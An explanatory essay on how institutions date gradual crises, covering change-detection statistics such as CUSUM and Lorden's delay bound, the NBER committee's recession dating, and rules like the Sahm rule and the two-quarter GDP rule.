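# Declaring slow crises from continuous data: recessions, famines, droughts and AI

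## How a gradual decline becomes a dated event

A slow crisis is a harmful change in a society or an environment that builds up gradually, with no single event to mark its start. Recessions, famines and droughts are the usual examples. Unlike an earthquake, which begins at a particular minute, a recession begins somewhere in a run of months in which output stops growing and then falls, and somebody has to decide which month was the first. Institutions make such decisions, including a committee of economists for recessions in the United States and an international classification system for famines. A gradual loss of human control over artificial intelligence, or a gradual collapse in a society's ability to tell what is true, would pose the same problem.

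In an imaginary fishing port, a boat normally lands 100 kilograms of fish a day, averaged over the month and corrected for the season. Because of weather and luck, the figure might be 108 one month and 93 another. The standard deviation, the usual measure of such scatter, is 10 kilograms. Then the fish stock starts to decline, and the monthly figures are 97, 104, 91, 99, 88 and 95. The crews complain, but they also complained in good years, and any one of these figures could have occurred in a healthy year.

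Four steps lead from the thinning stock to a useful response. First, the harbour office measures the catch per boat by collecting logbooks, and publishes the results. The catch per boat is an indicator, a measured series that serves as evidence about something nobody can observe directly, in this case the number of fish in the sea. Biologists then classify the stock as depleted or not by comparing the indicator with some criteria. The fisheries minister declares a crisis by telling the public that one exists. Finally, the ministry acts, perhaps by closing the fishing grounds and compensating the crews.

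Different people take these steps, and they have different reasons to hurry or stall. Biologists can classify a stock as depleted while the minister says nothing, and a minister can declare a crisis that the biologists have not found, because compensation is popular. A complaint that the authorities were slow should therefore specify which step was slow, since collecting logbook data faster will not help if the minister is delaying the declaration.

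### Threshold, rule or judgement

The biologists could decide in advance to count the stock as depleted once the monthly catch falls below 70 kilograms. Much of the appeal of a fixed threshold like this is that anyone with the figures can check it, and famine classification relies partly on such thresholds. But a threshold applied month by month doesn't take earlier months into account.

Factory engineers ran into this difficulty long ago. The Shewhart chart, a quality-control tool from the 1920s, raises an alarm when a single reading strays too far from normal, commonly by more than three standard deviations. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture, simulates ten normal samples followed by ten from a process whose average has risen slightly. None of the samples crosses the limit, so the chart misses the change. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential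 (Quickest) Change Detection*, note that the chart nevertheless has the best possible chance, for a given rate of false alarms, of catching a change at the moment it happens. It suits big, sudden changes. Bourazas calculates that a limit of three standard deviations is ideal for a shift of six, which at the port would mean a catch of 40 kilograms, a change people would notice without a chart.

A statistical rule can detect small, lasting changes better by adding up evidence over time. The classic example is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. Each month, the port would measure how far the catch fell short of normal, in standard deviations, subtract a small allowance, and add the result to a running total. If the total dropped below zero, it would be reset to zero, and if it passed a preset level, the alarm would sound. In healthy times the allowance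 brings the total back down, and only a run of poor months can raise it to the alarm level. In Bourazas's simulated samples, where the change to detect is a rise instead of a fall, the total is 1.57 after the tenth sample, 3.40 after the eleventh, 4.14 after the twelfth and 6.79 after the thirteenth, which is past the alarm level of 5.597.

The third method is expert judgement. The biologists consider the catch figures, the age of the fish, the water temperature and reports that half the fleet bought better nets last spring, and they argue until they agree. They can use evidence that the formulas were not designed to handle. Better nets, for example, would keep catches up as the stock shrank, so neither the threshold nor the CUSUM would detect the decline. However, outsiders cannot rerun the panel's decision. A panel, like a formula, has an average time between false alarms, but no one has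 chosen it, and no one can estimate it well if real crises come only a few times in a generation. In practice the three methods overlap, because experts choose the thresholds and often decide whether to believe the figures that cross them.

### Why a crisis has two dates

Bourazas's example contains two different dates. The alarm came at sample 13. To estimate when the change began, the lecture uses a simple convention, the first sample after the total last stood at zero, and this gives sample 8. Since the data are simulated, the right answer is available: sample 11. The alarm was two samples late and the estimated onset three samples early, because a few readings that were high by chance got swept into the episode. (The alarm was also lucky. An approximation in the same lecture puts the average delay for a shift of that size at about 22 samples.)

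An onset date is a claim about when a crisis began, and the announcement date is when somebody was willing to make that claim. The time between them is the announcement lag. Xie and colleagues make a parallel distinction in statistics between sequential detection, which tries to notice a change as it happens, and offline detection, which looks back over a complete record to locate one. A dating body has to do both, and the two conflict because waiting for another year of data usually makes the onset date more precise but delays the announcement by a year.

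Revised data can change the estimated onset of a decline, but not the date on which it was announced. Suppose some crews hand in their logbooks three months late, and they turn out to have caught very little. The harbour office lowers its spring figures, and the best estimate of the onset may move from June back to April. If the biologists had already announced June, they must now correct the date or leave the error in place. Biologists who have announced a wrong date once will wait longer the next time, so the prospect of revision lengthens the lag between onset and announcement even when the revisions turn out to be small.

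### What speed costs

A port that reacts to every poor month will close its fishery unnecessarily, but waiting for certainty means closing it after the fish have gone. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, call the first mistake being "trigger-happy". Xie and colleagues show both mistakes on one simulated series, whose average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. The shift is not visible in a plot. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) test with its alarm level at 2 detects it 60 observations late. Lowering the level to 1 makes the test react sooner, but it then raises a false alarm at observation 112.

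The best achievable balance has a fairly simple formula, which starts from the evidence in a single month's catch. Suppose the port fears a drop of $d$ standard deviations. Each month's score is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of that month's catch after such a drop divided by its probability in a healthy fishery. If catches follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the score is $d(x - d/2)$, where $x$ is the month's shortfall in standard deviations. Adding up the scores gives Page's running total again, with an allowance of $d/2$ and everything multiplied by $d$. In a healthy fishery $x$ averages zero, so the score averages $-d^2/2$ a month and the total keeps sinking. After the drop $x$ averages $d$, so the score averages $+d^2/2$.

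Now let $G$ be the average time between false alarms that the port is prepared to accept. If someone starts adding up scores in any given month of a healthy fishery, the chance that the sum ever reaches $\ln G$ is at most $1/G$. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, used this fact to show that a CUSUM with its alarm level at $\ln G$ gives, on average, at least $G$ months between false alarms. Evidence arrives at $d^2/2$ a month and the alarm needs $\ln G$ of it, so

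$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln G}{d^2/2}.$$

Lorden also proved that, as false alarms become very rare, no rule can have a shorter worst-case delay to first order. Bartroff and Tartakovsky add that George Moustakides strengthened the result in 1986 by proving that Page's rule is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure for every $G$.

If the port accepts one false alarm every 1,000 months, or about 83 years, then $\ln G$ is 6.9. The formula gives a delay of about 55 months for a drop of half a standard deviation, about 14 months for a drop of one, and about 3.5 months for a drop of two.

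These are first-order approximations for independent observations, and they are too high at this value of $G$. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009) computed the delays numerically for shifts of up to one standard deviation in *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*. For a shift of two standard deviations, the approximation in Bourazas's lecture is adequate.

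| Drop in standard deviations | Catch falls from 100 kg to | First-order delay, months | Closer estimate, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99 kg | 1,382 | 243 |
| 0.5 | 95 kg | 55 | 31 |
| 1 | 90 kg | 14 | 10 |
| 2 | 80 kg | 3.5 | 3.3 |

The real delays fall below the "bound" because it applies in the limit of very rare false alarms, and the simple formula leaves out a constant. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) gives a more exact version, which subtracts that constant from the logarithm. The simple formula is much better at predicting how much delay extra caution adds. For a drop of half a standard deviation, it predicts that going from one false alarm per 1,000 months to one per 10,000 should add 18 months. In the figures from Moustakides and colleagues, the delay rises from 31 months to 49.

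With monthly data and a modest decline, even the best possible rule takes an estimated two and a half years on average to detect the decline, so a body that announces a crisis a year after it began is not necessarily slow.

Real series break the assumptions in several ways, one of which is that neighbouring months tend to resemble each other. The lingering effect of one bad month then looks like accumulating evidence of a decline. In Bourazas's example, a chart designed to give one false alarm per 200 observations gives one per 38 when the correlation between neighbouring observations is 0.5. The usual remedy is to model the month-to-month carryover and run the CUSUM on the model's prediction errors. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) describes how Tze Leung Lai extended a weaker form of the theory, the first-order result, to dependent data in 1998, under certain regularity conditions.

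Provisional figures also delay detection. If late logbooks add an independent error half as large as the ordinary scatter, the variance rises by a quarter, and so does the first-order estimate of the delay, from 14 months to about 17. Waiting for final figures instead would be faster only if they arrived within about three months.

The formula assumes that the average drops in one step and stays down, but a slow crisis usually deepens. Liang and colleagues extended the theory to changes that grow after they start, using new waves of a pandemic as their example. In their theory, evidence of a steady decline accumulates slowly at first and then faster and faster. If the port's catch falls by half a kilogram every month, the first-order delay is about 26 months, by which time the average is down by some 13 kilograms. Changes that fade are harder to detect. If the monthly evidence shrinks quickly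 enough during the recovery, the theory's guarantee fails, and a short crisis can end before any careful rule detects it.

All of this assumes that the monitor knows what the crisis will look like in the data. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, tested detection without that knowledge, using language models that begin to make things up partway through an answer. With one false alarm allowed per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), Lorden's formula gave a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens. The best detector caught fewer than a third of the cases, and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. Itkin traces much of the gap to the detector's scoring, which extracted less than a quarter of the information in the data. A committee facing a new kind of crisis is also unlikely to get near the theoretical minimum.

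### A sharp line through a vague word

The delay also depends on how small a decline the port wants to detect. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) proves that a monitor can catch any fixed shift in an average, but that the delay grows without limit as the shift shrinks. No monitor is guaranteed to catch every decline, however slight, within a set time, so someone has to decide how large a decline must be to count.

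The word "depleted" is vague. Taking one kilogram off the average catch never turns a healthy stock into a depleted one, yet a hundred such steps leave no fish at all. "Recession", "famine" and "drought" are vague in the same way. An exact line can still be useful, as a speed limit of 50 is, even though nothing happens to a car at 51. Drivers know in advance what will get them fined, and the police don't have to argue about what "too fast" means at every stop. A line at 70 kilograms would help the port in similar ways. Crews could plan around it, biologists in the next port could compare their stock with this one, and a minister who preferred to wait would have to explain why 68 was fine.

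The choice of threshold still matters. A threshold of 98 kilograms would close the fishery in about two out of five healthy months, and one of 5 kilograms would close it too late to save the stock. Many values in between are defensible, and picking one of them matters more than finding the perfect one. An exception would be a system with two distinct states and little in between, such as a stock that either breeds or crashes, because the data themselves might then supply a threshold. Economists disagree about whether recessions are distinct states of this kind.

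The choice of starting point also determines how late a warning is judged to be. In the example of a decline of half a kilogram a month, the decline starts in month 0, the average reaches 90 kilograms in month 20, and the warning comes around month 26. That warning is more than two years late if the crisis began with the decline, but about six months late if it began at 90 kilograms.

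## The committee that dates United States recessions

A handful of academic economists decide when a recession in the United States started. They sit on the Business Cycle Dating Committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private, nonprofit research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The federal government publishes most of the data they use but does not date recessions itself. Conversable Economist (2020), an economics blog, defends this arrangement as probably wise because the dates have political implications.

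### How a private body got the job

The dates began as a research tool. Wesley Clair Mitchell, who helped to found the NBER in 1920 and became its first research director, wanted to know how prices, inventories, construction and much else behaved over booms and slumps, so he needed to identify when each slump began and ended. *NBER Business Cycle Dating* (Romer and Romer, 2019) traces this history. Christina and David Romer both sat on the committee at the time but wrote for themselves. Mitchell's colleague Willard Thorp had compiled a chronology of business conditions from contemporary accounts, and Simon Kuznets supervised the statistical work that refined it. The NBER published its first dates in March 1929, five months before the Great Depression began by the NBER's later dating.

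In 1946 Mitchell and Arthur Burns set out the method in *Measuring Business Cycles*. They looked for declines that many parts of the economy shared at about the same time. They decided against simply taking the middle month of all the individual peaks, because series differ in how closely they usually move with the rest and in whether they usually turn early or late. Where a series flattened before falling, they placed the peak in the last month of the flat stretch, a rule the committee still cited in 2003.

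In October 1961 the Department of Commerce began printing the NBER's peaks and troughs in a new monthly publication, *Business Cycle Developments*. According to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, a set of questions and answers last revised in October 2025, the department did not endorse these dates, but Romer and Romer think it treated them as essentially official. The government never compiled its own list, so everyone else came to rely on the NBER's.

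Until 1978, NBER researchers picked the dates and published them in books and articles, with no formal announcement. That year the NBER's president, Martin Feldstein, created the committee. Robert Hall of Stanford University chaired it for 46 years, until Valerie Ramey succeeded him in 2024. The NBER's president appoints specialists in macroeconomics and business cycles as members, after consulting the chairs of the committee and of the NBER's board. A new chair also needs the approval of the board's executive committee, but the government has no role in the appointments or the dating.

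### From six series to one month

The committee defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The three criteria are depth, diffusion and duration. A decline has to meet each to some degree, but an extreme result on one can make up for a weak one on another. Romer and Romer call the definition "quite vague", since it doesn't specify how large a "significant" decline is or how many months are "more than a few".

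The committee relies mainly on six monthly series, and over the years it has pointed out defects in all of them. "Real" here means adjusted for price changes.

| Monthly series | Known defect |
|---|---|
| Real personal income, less transfers such as benefits | Cheaper imports can raise it while employment falls |
| Payroll employment, from a survey of employers | Counts people on paid furlough as working, and can turn long after output |
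| Employment, from a survey of households | Noisier than the payroll figures |
| Real consumer spending | Usually accounts for little of the fall in output |
| Real manufacturing and trade sales | Cover mainly goods |
| Industrial production | Covers mainly goods, a declining part of the economy |

The committee uses no fixed weights, and its members can consider other series. According to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating*, they have relied most in recent decades on income less transfers and payroll employment. Gross domestic product (GDP), the broadest measure of output, comes out only quarterly, so it matters most for a separate chronology of quarters. Famine analysts call this way of weighing conflicting indicators together without a formula "convergence of evidence".

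The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement November 26, 2001* (2001) explains the committee's reasoning in unusual detail. Before choosing a date, the members had to decide whether there had been a recession. They imagined that the economy would start recovering immediately after the latest data, and asked whether the decline so far would still count as a recession. Industrial production had fallen by close to 6 per cent, compared with an average of 4.6 per cent in the previous six recessions. Employment had fallen by about 0.7 per cent, compared with an average of 1.1 per cent in those recessions.

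The October employment figures, the first to reflect the attacks of 11 September, convinced the committee that a recession had begun in March. The committee acknowledged that without the attacks the decline might have been too mild to count as a recession.

The committee then had to choose a month, and the indicators never agree on one. At the seven peaks from 1960 to 2001, sales peaked anywhere from ten months before the committee's date to one month after it, and employment anywhere from one month before to eleven months after. In the 2001 episode, sales and industrial production had turned down in the second half of 2000, while income had not yet peaked. The committee chose March 2001 because total employment peaked then. Until that month, the rest of the economy had been growing faster than manufacturing was shrinking.

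By convention, the peak month is the last month of the expansion, and the trough month is the last month of the recession. "Recession" therefore refers to the direction of economic activity, not its level. At the fishing port, a recession would end when the catch stopped falling, even if hardly any fish were left.

### February 2020: two months were enough

On 8 June 2020 the committee announced that economic activity had peaked in February. The NBER (2020) explained that the pandemic had distorted some of the usual evidence. Payroll employment reached a clear peak in February, but the payroll survey counts workers on paid furlough as employed, and their number had suddenly become very large. The committee therefore also looked at the household survey, which leaves these workers out. Employment in that survey was level from December to February and fell steeply in March.

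Both surveys cover the week or pay period that contains the 12th of the month, so they missed the collapse in the second half of March. The committee therefore used new claims for unemployment insurance, which it had dismissed as noisy in 2001. It also looked more closely than usual at consumer spending, because this time a drop in spending accounted for a very large part of the drop in output. Consumer spending and income less transfers both peaked in February.

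Economic activity fell so much in March 2020 that the first quarter as a whole was weaker than the fourth quarter of 2019. The committee therefore put the quarterly peak in the fourth quarter of 2019 and the monthly peak in February 2020, even though February is in the first quarter.

A formula can't easily replace this kind of expert judgement. Someone setting the formula's weights in 2019 would have given payrolls a large weight and unemployment claims little or none, and would have had no reason to expect furloughs on that scale.

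The duration criterion was hard to apply in June 2020 because nobody knew how long the downturn would last. The committee decided that the downturn was deep and widespread enough to be a recession, however brief it turned out to be. On July 19, 2021, the NBER announced that the committee had placed the trough in April 2020. That made the recession two months long, the shortest in a chronology that goes back to 1854. The previous shortest, in 1980, lasted six months.

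The 2020 recession lasted two months, which is hardly "more than a few". But few people would have found a list of recessions more useful if it left out an unprecedented collapse because it ended too soon. The drawback of letting depth make up for duration is that outsiders cannot work out in advance how deep a short decline must be to count as a recession. The 2020 case was so extreme that it gives little guidance about, say, a moderate decline that lasts four months.

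### November 2001: output recovered, jobs did not

A harder decision came in July 2003, when the committee had to say whether the recession that began in March 2001 was over. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement July 17, 2003* (2003) reports that real GDP had risen 4.0 per cent from its low in the third quarter of 2001 and stood 3.3 per cent above its pre-recession peak. Income less transfers and real sales had also passed their old peaks, but industrial production had not, and employment had not begun to recover. Since November 2001 payrolls had shrunk by almost a million jobs, and unemployment had risen from 5.6 to 6.4 per cent.

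The committee based its decision on output. Its members reasoned that GDP was now so far above its old peak that any new downturn would be a separate recession, so the old one must have ended.

The committee dated the trough to November 2001 by elimination. GDP grew strongly in the fourth quarter, which ruled out a later trough. It also ruled out December, because activity would then have had to fall for most of the quarter. September was a serious candidate because sales and a private firm's monthly estimates of GDP were lowest then. But income, employment and industrial production all fell well below their September levels over the next two months. The committee also attributed part of September's weakness to the attacks, which it discounted as it would a strike, although in 2001 it had counted the damage from the same attacks towards the depth of the recession. It chose November over October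 because industrial production and sales fell sharply between the two months and employment fell moderately, although income rose very slightly and monthly GDP rose moderately.

Democrats on Congress's Joint Economic Committee replied the same day with *Recession Not Over for Workers* (2003), which counted 1.1 million private-sector jobs lost since the recession had supposedly ended.

The critics could also have pointed out that the committee had changed its preferred indicator. In November 2001 it gave "relatively little weight" to real GDP and described employment as probably the most reliable single indicator, but in July 2003 it called real GDP the single best measure of economic activity. Payrolls bottomed out in July 2003, according to the Council of Economic Advisers' *Economic Report of the President* (2004), so a recession dated by employment alone would have lasted 28 months instead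 of eight.

The committee defended its choice by citing precedent. GDP's turning points had never been very far from the committee's past dates, whereas employment's had been off by ten months or more at the 1973 peak and the 1991 trough. The committee conceded that using revised data might have affected the comparison. In a memo that October, the NBER (2003) described definitions based on employment, or on the share of the economy's resources in use, as "defensible". It added that the recession might not have ended yet under either definition. But switching would have made the 2001 recession inconsistent with all the earlier ones. That argument is stronger for a historian comparing recessions than for someone who wants to know whether the job market is still getting worse.

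### How late the announcements come

The committee has dated twelve turning points since 1980, two for each of six recessions.

| Peak | Announced | Lag, months | Months of recession left | Trough | Announced | Lag, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | June 1980 | 5 | 1 | July 1980 | July 1981 | 12 |
| July 1981 | January 1982 | 6 | 10 | November 1982 | July 1983 | 8 |
| July 1990 | April 1991 | 9 | None, over a month earlier | March 1991 | December 1992 | 21 |
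| March 2001 | November 2001 | 8 | None, final month | November 2001 | July 2003 | 20 |
| December 2007 | December 2008 | 12 | 6 | June 2009 | September 2010 | 15 |
| February 2020 | June 2020 | 4 | None, over two months earlier | April 2020 | July 2021 | 15 |

The committee took between 4 and 12 months to announce peaks, with a median of 7, and between 8 and 21 months to announce troughs, with a median of 15. In three of the six recessions, it announced the start only in the month of the trough or later. The NBER's announcement of April 25, 1991 refers to "the current US recession", which the committee later determined had ended in March. In July 1981, the committee announced that an expansion had begun a year earlier, after the 1980 trough. It later dated the peak of that expansion to July 1981, the same month as the announcement.

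Finding the right month explains only part of the delay. All the indicators clearly showed a trough in April 2020, but the committee still took 15 months to announce it. It was applying the same test as in 2001, in reverse. It names a trough only when it is confident that the recovery has been long and strong enough for a new downturn, even an immediate one, to count as a separate recession.

Data revisions add to the wait. The NBER's announcement of September 20, 2010 came after revisions to the national accounts in July and August, which clarified how output had moved in 2009.

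The committee also refuses to use forecasts, and an early case supports that policy. According to the NBER's announcement of December 31, 1979, forecasters almost unanimously expected a recession in early 1980, and the members themselves thought activity might have peaked in the summer of 1979. They waited for more data and eventually dated the peak to January 1980. If they had announced a recession in December, they would probably have dated its onset about half a year too early.

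In April 2010 the committee met and declined to name a trough, and one member, Robert Gordon, published a dissent. Frankel (2010), another member, thought that the recession was probably over but defended the decision to wait. He wrote that there was still a chance, "greater than 1%", of a steep new fall, after which the committee might have had to retract a trough it had announced. He saw the committee's role as being definitive rather than first. In the terms of the fishing port, the committee has set its alarm level very high. It has not retracted any of its twelve announcements, but its caution has delayed them by months.

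The committee's delay is tolerable because hardly anyone waits for it before acting. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cut its main interest rate eleven times in 2001, while the committee did not announce that year's recession until 26 November. The Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* (2008) says that policymakers cannot wait for an official declaration because by then the recession "may be history", and that there is often little doubt about a recession well before the committee dates it. Frankel answered "Probably none" when reporters asked what importance investors, workers and consumers should attach to the committee's statement of April 2010.

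The committee announced no turning point in 2025 or the first half of 2026, and in June 2026 the NBER's website still listed February 2020 as the latest peak and April 2020 as the latest trough. According to EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no signals on Dec. 2* (2026), none of four common recession gauges had crossed its threshold by early December. But because announcements lag by 4 to 12 months, the lack of one is poor evidence about the most recent months.

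### Changing a date after the fact

Before the committee existed, NBER researchers made only small changes to the dates. By 1961 they had made five revisions to the interwar chronology, such as moving a trough from May to June 1938 after the compilers of several series had revised their figures. In 1975 they made four more: they moved the 1957 peak from July to August, the 1960 peak from May to April, the 1969 peak from November to December, and the 1954 trough from August to May. There have been no changes since 1978.

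The committee came closest to changing a date with the March 2001 peak. *Did recession begin in 2000?* (Gongloff, 2004) reported that in January 2004 the committee was considering moving the peak to as early as November 2000. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers listed the reasons for a move. Revised figures had shifted the peak in industrial production from September to June 2000, and in sales from August to June. Income, which had shown no peak when the committee made its decision, now had one in October 2000. The peak in employment had moved from March to February 2001, and monthly estimates of GDP also peaked that February.

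Using those estimates was controversial. Lakshman Achuthan, of the rival Economic Cycle Research Institute, objected that a focus on GDP would play down jobs and break with the way the NBER had always dated recessions. A further revision then moved the employment peak back to March 2001, as Mandel (2004) noted in February in *So When Exactly Did the Recession Begin?*, but the committee did not change its date.

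Romer and Romer think the NBER should be more willing to revise its recession dates. A recession date is an estimate, and they see no more reason to freeze it than to freeze GDP, which statisticians revise whenever better data arrive. Through the 1970s, NBER researchers gave some weight to unemployment and to series not adjusted for inflation. The committee now uses neither, so the evidence behind even the postwar dates varies somewhat. If the NBER changed the definition again, for instance by adopting the Romers' proposal to look at economic slack (idle workers and capacity), it would have another reason to recheck the old dates. The Romers also point out that Burns and Mitchell expected revisions, having admitted that they set most of the early dates "in something of a hurry".

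The Romers think a review of the period since 1948 would probably not add or remove a recession, or move any date far. One date that might move is the start of the 2007–09 recession. The NBER counts the first quarter of 2008 as part of it, but a statistical model that the Romers ran put the probability of recession in that quarter at only 21 per cent.

Frankel argued in 2010 for leaving dates fixed. People accept the committee's long wait in exchange for a definitive answer, so regularly revising the dates would undermine, "a bit", its reason for existing. He also argued that correcting the 1957 peak by one month would help very few people, while every review would give politicians something to lobby for.

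The Romers have the better argument on accuracy. The committee decides for itself whether it has made a mistake, so its unbroken record since 1978 is weak evidence that the dates are right. The worry about lobbying is more serious, but the NBER could reduce it by reviewing dates on a timetable fixed in advance, as statisticians do with GDP. That would make it harder to see a motive in the timing of a revision.

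The Romers find a much bigger problem with the oldest dates. Mitchell and his colleagues set the dates before 1929 using narrative accounts and a few composite indexes. Most of these indexes measured deviations from a trend and included prices and financial series. Modern dates are based on actual declines in broad, inflation-adjusted series. The Romers describe the two sets of dates as "not remotely comparable" and recommend that the NBER either redate the early period or present its dates separately.

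The NBER still lists recessions from 1854 to 2020 in a single table, in which their average length falls from 21.6 months before 1919 to 10.3 months after 1945. Removing the trend from the data tends to move peaks earlier and troughs later, which makes recessions look longer. Some of the apparent improvement must therefore come from the change of method, but measuring how much would require redating the nineteenth-century recessions.

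### Attempts to move the dates

The committee's dates have few direct consequences, and that is probably its best protection from political pressure. No benefit starts and no tax changes automatically when it announces a recession. A politician who wants a different date would gain only a talking point, and can usually find an easier one. The members also keep each other's remarks in meetings confidential, and as a committee they decline to comment on the current state of the economy.

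According to Frankel's 2024 summary of their case, critics say the committee causes needless delay and substitutes the judgement of "unelected elite professors" for the simple rule, common in other countries, that two consecutive quarters of falling GDP make a recession. Romer and Romer reply that a single arbiter prevents confusion and stops people from picking dates to suit their own agendas. There is some evidence that people have tried to pick dates in this way.

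According to Mandel, the Reagan administration tried in the early 1980s to persuade the NBER to merge the recessions of 1980 and 1981–82 into one, which the administration could then have called the "Carter Recession" after Reagan's predecessor. The committee kept the two separate. In its announcement of January 6, 1982, the NBER said the committee had reviewed the 1980 dates and reaffirmed them. Not every indicator had regained its old peak by the summer of 1981, but the members considered the rebound after the 1980 recession a clear recovery.

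Ten years later, the timing of an announcement mattered more than its content. Mandel writes that George H. W. Bush's administration spent the 1992 election season hoping the committee would declare the 1990–91 recession over. The committee did so on 22 December, seven weeks after Bush lost. The 21-month wait is still the longest on record, and Republicans might understandably have resented it.

The stated reasons are plausible, however. According to the NBER's announcement of December 22, 1992, real GDP did not pass its old peak until the third quarter of 1992. The first estimate for that quarter would normally have appeared in late October, days before the election. Employment and income also kept falling very slightly until the winter of 1991–92. Mandel describes hopes in the White House but no campaign against the committee.

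On 9 February 2004, while the committee was still considering whether to move the March 2001 peak, the Council of Economic Advisers published its annual report, which used the last quarter of 2000 as the start of the recession. That date put the start under President Bill Clinton instead of George W. Bush, who had taken office in January 2001 and was running for re-election. The council's chairman, Gregory Mankiw, told reporters that the council had looked at the data and "made the call". Hall protested that the federal government was intervening in the process for the first time.

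Mandel called the move manipulation in an opinion column for *BusinessWeek*, but conceded that some key series had peaked in mid-2000. The council's argument had some merit, since the median peak of the five series it used was October 2000. The committee had no fixed weights, so it had no formula to set against the council's and had to keep relying on its judgement. That judgement was also open to suspicion, because any move to 2000 would now have looked like a favour to the president. Its members denied that politics played any part. "Nobody has even hinted at politics," Frankel, who had served on Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, said in the Southeast Missourian's *Recession panel says it is re-examining starting date*.

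The government's date did not catch on. Fifteen years later, Romer and Romer knew of no rival chronology of modern US recessions that attracted significant attention. The White House soon stopped offering its own dates. When the committee announced in December 2008 that a second recession had begun under the same president, his spokesman Tony Fratto avoided the word "recession" but said that the NBER "determines the start and end dates of business cycles" (PBS 2008).

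## Formulas that date recessions without a committee

In 2004 the White House picked its own date for a recession, and the committee had no formula to counter it with. Several formulas exist, and anyone can run them on published figures. If one worked as well as the committee, there would be little reason to wait months for economists to decide. The formulas also bear on whether a recession is a distinct state of the economy or the part of a continuous range of good and bad quarters that falls below a line somebody drew.

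### Two quarters of falling output

Under the best-known rule, a recession is two consecutive quarters of falling real GDP. Julius Shiskin, who then ran the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, popularised it in a newspaper article in 1974. People remember the two-quarter rule, but he listed it alongside tests of how far activity had fallen and how many industries were shedding jobs.

The two-quarter rule can take as long as the committee does. The first estimate of GDP appears about a month after a quarter ends, so a decline that starts on the first day of a quarter takes seven months to satisfy the rule, the same as the committee's median lag for peaks. The rule also misses the 2001 recession, because output fell in the first and third quarters of that year but rose in the second.

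In 2022 the rule failed in the opposite direction. On 28 July the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles GDP, estimated that output had shrunk at an annual rate of 0.9 per cent in the second quarter, after shrinking at a rate of 1.6 per cent in the first. A month later, BEA's *Gross Domestic Product (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary), Second Quarter 2022* (2022) put the second-quarter fall at 0.6 per cent.

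By the two-quarter rule, the United States was in recession in 2022. Frankel's *BEA revision confirms no recession in 2022* quotes a commentator who was "highly confident" that it was. The White House answered that two quarters of falling GDP was not the official definition, which its critics saw as evasive. One critic, quoted in the economics blog Econbrowser's post *Lessons in Why We Don’t Judge Recessions on the Basis of GDP* (2024), said the rule had been "the understanding for the last 100 years". It can't have been, since official quarterly GDP figures start in 1947.

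Most other evidence pointed to growth. Frankel notes that employers were adding jobs much faster than the labour force was growing, and that industrial production was expanding. The economy's total income, which in principle equals its total output, also rose, though BEA (2022) put the increases at only 0.8 and 0.1 per cent. The average of the income and output measures still fell in both quarters, so the rule would have indicated a recession even if it had used this broader measure. The committee was free to give more weight to jobs, and it announced no recession.

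In September 2024, BEA's *2024 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2024) replaced the fall in the second quarter of 2022 with a rise of 0.3 per cent, which left only one negative quarter. No other quarter from 2019 to 2023 changed direction. Frankel saw the revision as a vindication of the committee. But the sign of that quarter may not be final, because BEA reopened the 2022 figures in its 2025 and 2026 updates.

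The rule is fragile because its threshold is zero and revisions in the 2024 update averaged 0.3 points, ignoring sign, so a revision can move a quarter close to zero to the other side. The first estimate for the first quarter of 2025 was also a fall, of 0.3 per cent, but a chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth of 0.1 per cent for that quarter.

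### The Sahm rule and the false alarm of 2024

In 2019 Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, proposed a rule based on unemployment. She wanted a trigger for automatic payments to households, so that help would go out early in a recession. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force (people who have a job or are looking for one) without work. Let $\bar u_t$ be the average rate over month $t$ and the two months before it. The rule compares this with the lowest such average in the previous 12 months:

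$$S_t = \bar u_t - \min(\bar u_{t-1}, \dots, \bar u_{t-12}).$$

A reading of 0.5 percentage points or more signals a recession. The three-month average smooths out noise, and measuring from the recent low lets the rule work whether normal unemployment is 4 or 6 per cent.

The unemployment figures for July 2024 triggered the Sahm rule. The rate was 4.0 per cent in May, 4.1 in June and 4.3 in July, an average of 4.13. The lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months was 3.6, from rates of 3.7, 3.6 and 3.5 in May, June and July 2023. The difference was 0.53 percentage points.

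No recession followed. The reading rose to 0.57 in August and was back below the threshold by October. Sahm had warned that the rule might give a false signal this time, because immigration was adding to the labour force. Suppose 960 people out of a labour force of 1,000 have jobs, so unemployment is 4 per cent. If five more people arrive and start looking for work, 45 out of 1,005 are unemployed, and the rate rises by about half a point, to 4.5 per cent, although nobody has lost a job. A committee can ask why unemployment has risen and discount the figure, but the rule uses only the unemployment rate.

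### Hamilton's two regimes

Both rules depend on numbers that somebody chose. In 1989 the economist James Hamilton proposed a way to estimate the dividing line from the data instead. His model assumes that the economy is always in one of two regimes, each with its own typical growth rate. Romer and Romer use a simple version of it.

In their version, growth in any quarter equals the average for the current regime plus random scatter. The economy may switch regimes between quarters, and the chance of a switch depends on the current regime but not on how long it has lasted. If the chance of leaving a regime is $p$ each quarter, the regime lasts $1/p$ quarters on average.

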